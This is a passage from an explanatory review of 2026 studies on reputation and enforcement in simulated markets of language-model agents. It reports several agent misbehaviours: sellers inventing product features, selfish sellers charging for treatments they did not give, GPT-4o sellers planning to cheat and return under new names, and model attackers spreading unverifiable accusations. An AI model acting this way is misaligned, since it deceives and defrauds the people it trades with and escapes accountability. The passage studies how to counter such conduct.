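Firms may also replace their agents with whichever kind has been earning most. Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) simulated this in a prisoner's dilemma with the weekly trade's payoffs. Four language models each wrote 25 aggressive, 25 cooperative and 25 neutral strategies, and a model from the same company turned them into programs. The programs played matches of 1,000 rounds, with and without a 10% chance that each move would flip.

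Selection followed a Moran process, a standard model of evolution in a small population. There were 12 agents, each with one of the three attitudes, and in every match an agent used a randomly chosen strategy with its attitude. At each step one agent was copied, with high earners more likely to be chosen, and the copy replaced an agent picked at random. Each run continued until all 12 agents had the same attitude. The table shows how many of 500 runs ended with only aggressive agents, starting from four agents with each attitude and using the default prompt.

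| Model | No errors | 10% of moves flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2% | 24% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2% | 20% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14% | 31% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 2% | 14% |

With noise, aggressive strategies won a larger share of runs under all 12 combinations of model and prompt. They would win a third of runs if attitude made no difference to earnings, and they exceeded that share in only three combinations. Noise therefore mostly reduced their disadvantage without giving them an advantage.

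The payoffs suggest why. Two tit-for-tat agents each earn 3 a week without errors and average 2.25 in the long run with them. Two agents that always defect each earn 1 without errors and 1.29 with them, because they sometimes cooperate by mistake. Errors therefore shrink the gap between the pairs from 2 to about 1, so luck decides more of the runs.

Outcomes were worse when most agents started out aggressive. When eight of the 12 did, 52% to 77% of the runs with errors ended with every agent aggressive, compared with 12% to 65% of the runs without errors.

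These results don't measure how often a model would choose to be aggressive, because the prompts asked for aggressive strategies. They also rest on one set of 75 strategies for each model and prompt. The errors could turn breach into performance as well as performance into breach, whereas accidents in trade mostly cause breach. No agent could refuse a partner or learn about its past, which are a market's main defences.

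### Sanctions, complaints and mediators in a simulated market

Ng and Shen (2026) gave agents those defences in *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies*. Eighteen agents running DeepSeek-V3 each made one of three goods and needed the other two. A unit cost 1 to make and was worth 3 to an agent that needed it. An agent that received an offer could accept it, refuse it, or take the goods and send nothing back. All agents could send messages and remembered how each partner had behaved.

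Four programs that always cheated joined the market after round 50, four more after round 100, and another eight after round 150. The table shows the average honest agent's total earnings.

| Arrangement added to messages | First 50 rounds | All 200 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Mediator that carries out trades | 359 | 1,556 |
| Freedom to drop and add partners | 339 | 1,352 |
| Regulator with fines and suspensions | 318 | 1,288 |
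| Nothing | 318 | 1,209 |
| Contracts with a penalty for breach | 271 | 1,130 |
| Public reputation score | 283 | 1,105 |
| Complaints to an adjudicator, for a fee | 206 | 852 |
| Sanctions that the punisher pays for | 189 | 685 |

Both arrangements that shut out offenders worked better than messages alone. In one, agents could drop partners who cheated them. In the other, a regulator warned an offender, then fined it, then suspended it for three rounds, and relaxed the penalties after two clean rounds. But the programmed cheats never reformed, so this market could not show the value of letting offenders return.

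Sanctions let an agent spend 1 to take 3 from another. Ng and Shen attribute the poor result of sanctions to free-riding, since every agent would like someone else to pay for the punishment. Free-riding can't be the whole explanation, because agents that merely failed to punish would have earned about as much as agents without sanctions. The agents with sanctions earned far less, even before the cheats arrived, presumably because they spent part of their earnings on hurting each other.

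The weak result for contracts contradicts *CoopEval*, in which players settled on one contract before one game. Here, agents had to propose, review and sign a contract for each deal. They completed only 2,717 trades, compared with 12,563 when they could only talk, and breached 21% of the contracts that fell due. Agents could use a mediator for free with a single instruction, and did so for 58% of their trades.

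Each arrangement had only one run, with one model, so the small gaps in the table mean little. The same goes for a later test in which Ng and Shen replaced the simple cheats with language models that tried to wreck the mediated market. The most effective version cut honest agents' earnings by 13%, but an early version raised them by 14%. The attackers cited real trades, which honest agents could check, and added accusations about motives, which they could not check, for example that a partner was saving its best prices for someone else.

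### Ratings based on complaints

A platform can lower a seller's rating after a breach, but it may learn of the breach only from complaints, and some satisfied buyers complain by mistake. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth*, designed a penalty for this case. Their LLM sellers wrote product listings and often invented features to win sales. The penalty in each round is

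c × (1 + λr) × max(0, D − τ),

where D is the share of buyers who complain, r is the seller's current rating from 0 to 1, and c and λ set the severity. The platform overlooks any complaint rate up to τ. Ratings also recover a little each round, so a seller that stops lying regains its customers.

When 5% of satisfied buyers complained by mistake and the allowance τ was 7.5%, honest sellers kept all their sales. They kept 91% under a flat penalty with no allowance, and 96% under three established rating methods. The factor λr makes the penalty up to 4.6 times as harsh for top-rated sellers, because Yang and colleagues assume that buyers check trusted sellers' claims less carefully.

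The allowance lets sellers tell some lies without penalty. If 30% of misled buyers complain, a seller that invents a tenth of its added claims draws complaints from 7.5% of buyers, too few to trigger a penalty. If misled buyers complain hardly more often than satisfied ones, no threshold can separate honest sellers from liars.

A lower rating alone did not make the sellers more honest. They changed their listings only when they also received a note, after each fall in the rating, to reconsider their recent changes. With a version of the note that stayed in memory, the share of invented claims fell by 57 and 62 percentage points in the two models that lied most, and by 17 and 34 in the other two. A principal that wants its agent to protect its reputation should therefore make sure the agent sees its rating and knows what affects it.

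### Buyers that look only at the price

Reputation also depends on buyers acting on what they know. *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (Erlei and Meub, 2026) studied markets for credence goods, such as car repairs, where the seller knows better than the buyer what the buyer needs. Four GPT-5.1 sellers competed for four GPT-5.1 buyers over 16 rounds. Each buyer had a big or a small problem. A cheap treatment cost the seller 2 and fixed only small problems, while an expensive one cost 6 and fixed both. A buyer gained 10 if the treatment worked and lost the price if it didn't.

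Sellers told to maximise their own income almost always planned to give the cheap treatment and charge for the expensive one. Buyers stayed away at first, but by round 4 competition had pushed prices down and nearly all of them bought. They judged offers mostly by price and gave little weight to how much the seller could gain by cheating.

In some markets, buyers could recognise each seller and remember how it had treated them. This reduced buyers' earnings when sellers were told to be selfish. The buyers together earned $55 over the 16 rounds, compared with $160 when sellers were anonymous and the $102 they would have earned by never buying. When sellers had no stated goal, being able to recognise them raised buyers' earnings from $103 to $184.

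These buyers did not share information, and everyone knew when the game would end, so in theory reputation plays no role here. But the buyers kept buying even when they could see that a treatment had failed. Two other changes worked much better. In single-round markets, requiring sellers to fix the problem brought in all the buyers. In both kinds of market, sellers instructed to care about fairness or joint income seldom left a problem unsolved.

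### New names and changed models

An offender can also escape its record by changing its name. In *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets*, Lei, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-4o sellers in a simulated online shop about their plans. All of them intended to cheat near the end, and 63% showed signs of planning to return under a new identity. Their answers may overstate what they would have done unprompted.

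In 2001, Eric Friedman and Paul Resnick proved that when new names are free, no arrangement does better than making every newcomer pay dues (reported in Hu, Rong and Van Kleek, *Dissociative Identity*, 2026). In the weekly trade, a newcomer could ship its first batch without payment. Like the one-week penance, this deters cheating at a δ of 2/3, because a cheat that changes its name has to pay the dues again. But honest newcomers pay them too, and some may decide not to enter.

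A refundable deposit is cheaper for honest traders, though it ties up cash. Lei and colleagues let sellers back a claim of high quality with an $8 deposit. A buyer who paid $1 to prove the claim false won the deposit. Selling a poor product as a good one earned $6, so a seller lost $2 overall if a buyer proved the claim false. With deposits, sales of misdescribed goods fell from an average of 46 per run to 14, and both buyers and sellers earned more. Deposits had much less effect in a price war, where such sales averaged 8.0 with deposits and 9.8 without.

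A trader can also keep its name while its behaviour changes. Suppose a supplier's agent has kept 98 of 100 agreements, and its developers then switch to a model that breaks three in ten. After ten more deals, its record is typically 105 out of 110, which still looks excellent. Developers can cause a similar change by accident, for example by reformatting a prompt.

Hu and colleagues propose tying an agent's identity cryptographically to its model, prompt, tools and memory, so that any change triggers a new evaluation and resets its reputation. Someone would have to decide how large a change counts, because if every small one did, a firm that fixed a security fault would lose a reputation built over years, and might put off the repair. A milder rule would keep the old record but lower the agent's order limit until the new version had completed a few deals.

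Hu and colleagues argue that reputation cannot work for language-model agents at all, because an agent can be copied, reset or replaced and does not suffer from a bad name. They prefer systems that monitor agents and block forbidden actions as they happen, although they concede that such systems raise unsolved problems too. The argument is strongest for agents with no identifiable owner. A company that buys parts through an agent keeps its bank account, its legal identity and its need for suppliers when it changes models. If the record belongs to the company, a bad one still costs it money, and the company can change the agent. Hu and colleagues accept that this works while an operator can be found, but expect it to fail as agents delegate to other agents.

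### When many agents fail together

Reputation systems compare traders as if their failures were separate. But agents that share a model may fail at the same time, and Hu and colleagues cite a 2025 index in which most AI agents relied on GPT, Claude or Gemini models. There seems to be little evidence on how often such simultaneous failures happen.

Suppose a buyer has ten suppliers, and each fails by accident in 5% of weeks. If the failures are independent, five or more will fail in the same week about once every 300 years. But if all ten use the same model, one faulty update can stop them all at once. A backup supplier that uses that model would not help, and excluding every supplier that failed would leave the market with none.

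Before lowering a supplier's rating, a buyer's agent could therefore check whether unrelated suppliers failed in the same week. If they did, a common fault is more likely than many suppliers cheating at once, and a short wait will do less harm than ending ten relationships. The buyer could also keep a backup supplier whose agent runs on a different model. This would require suppliers to disclose which models they use, and the buyer might have to accept a worse supplier to get that variety.
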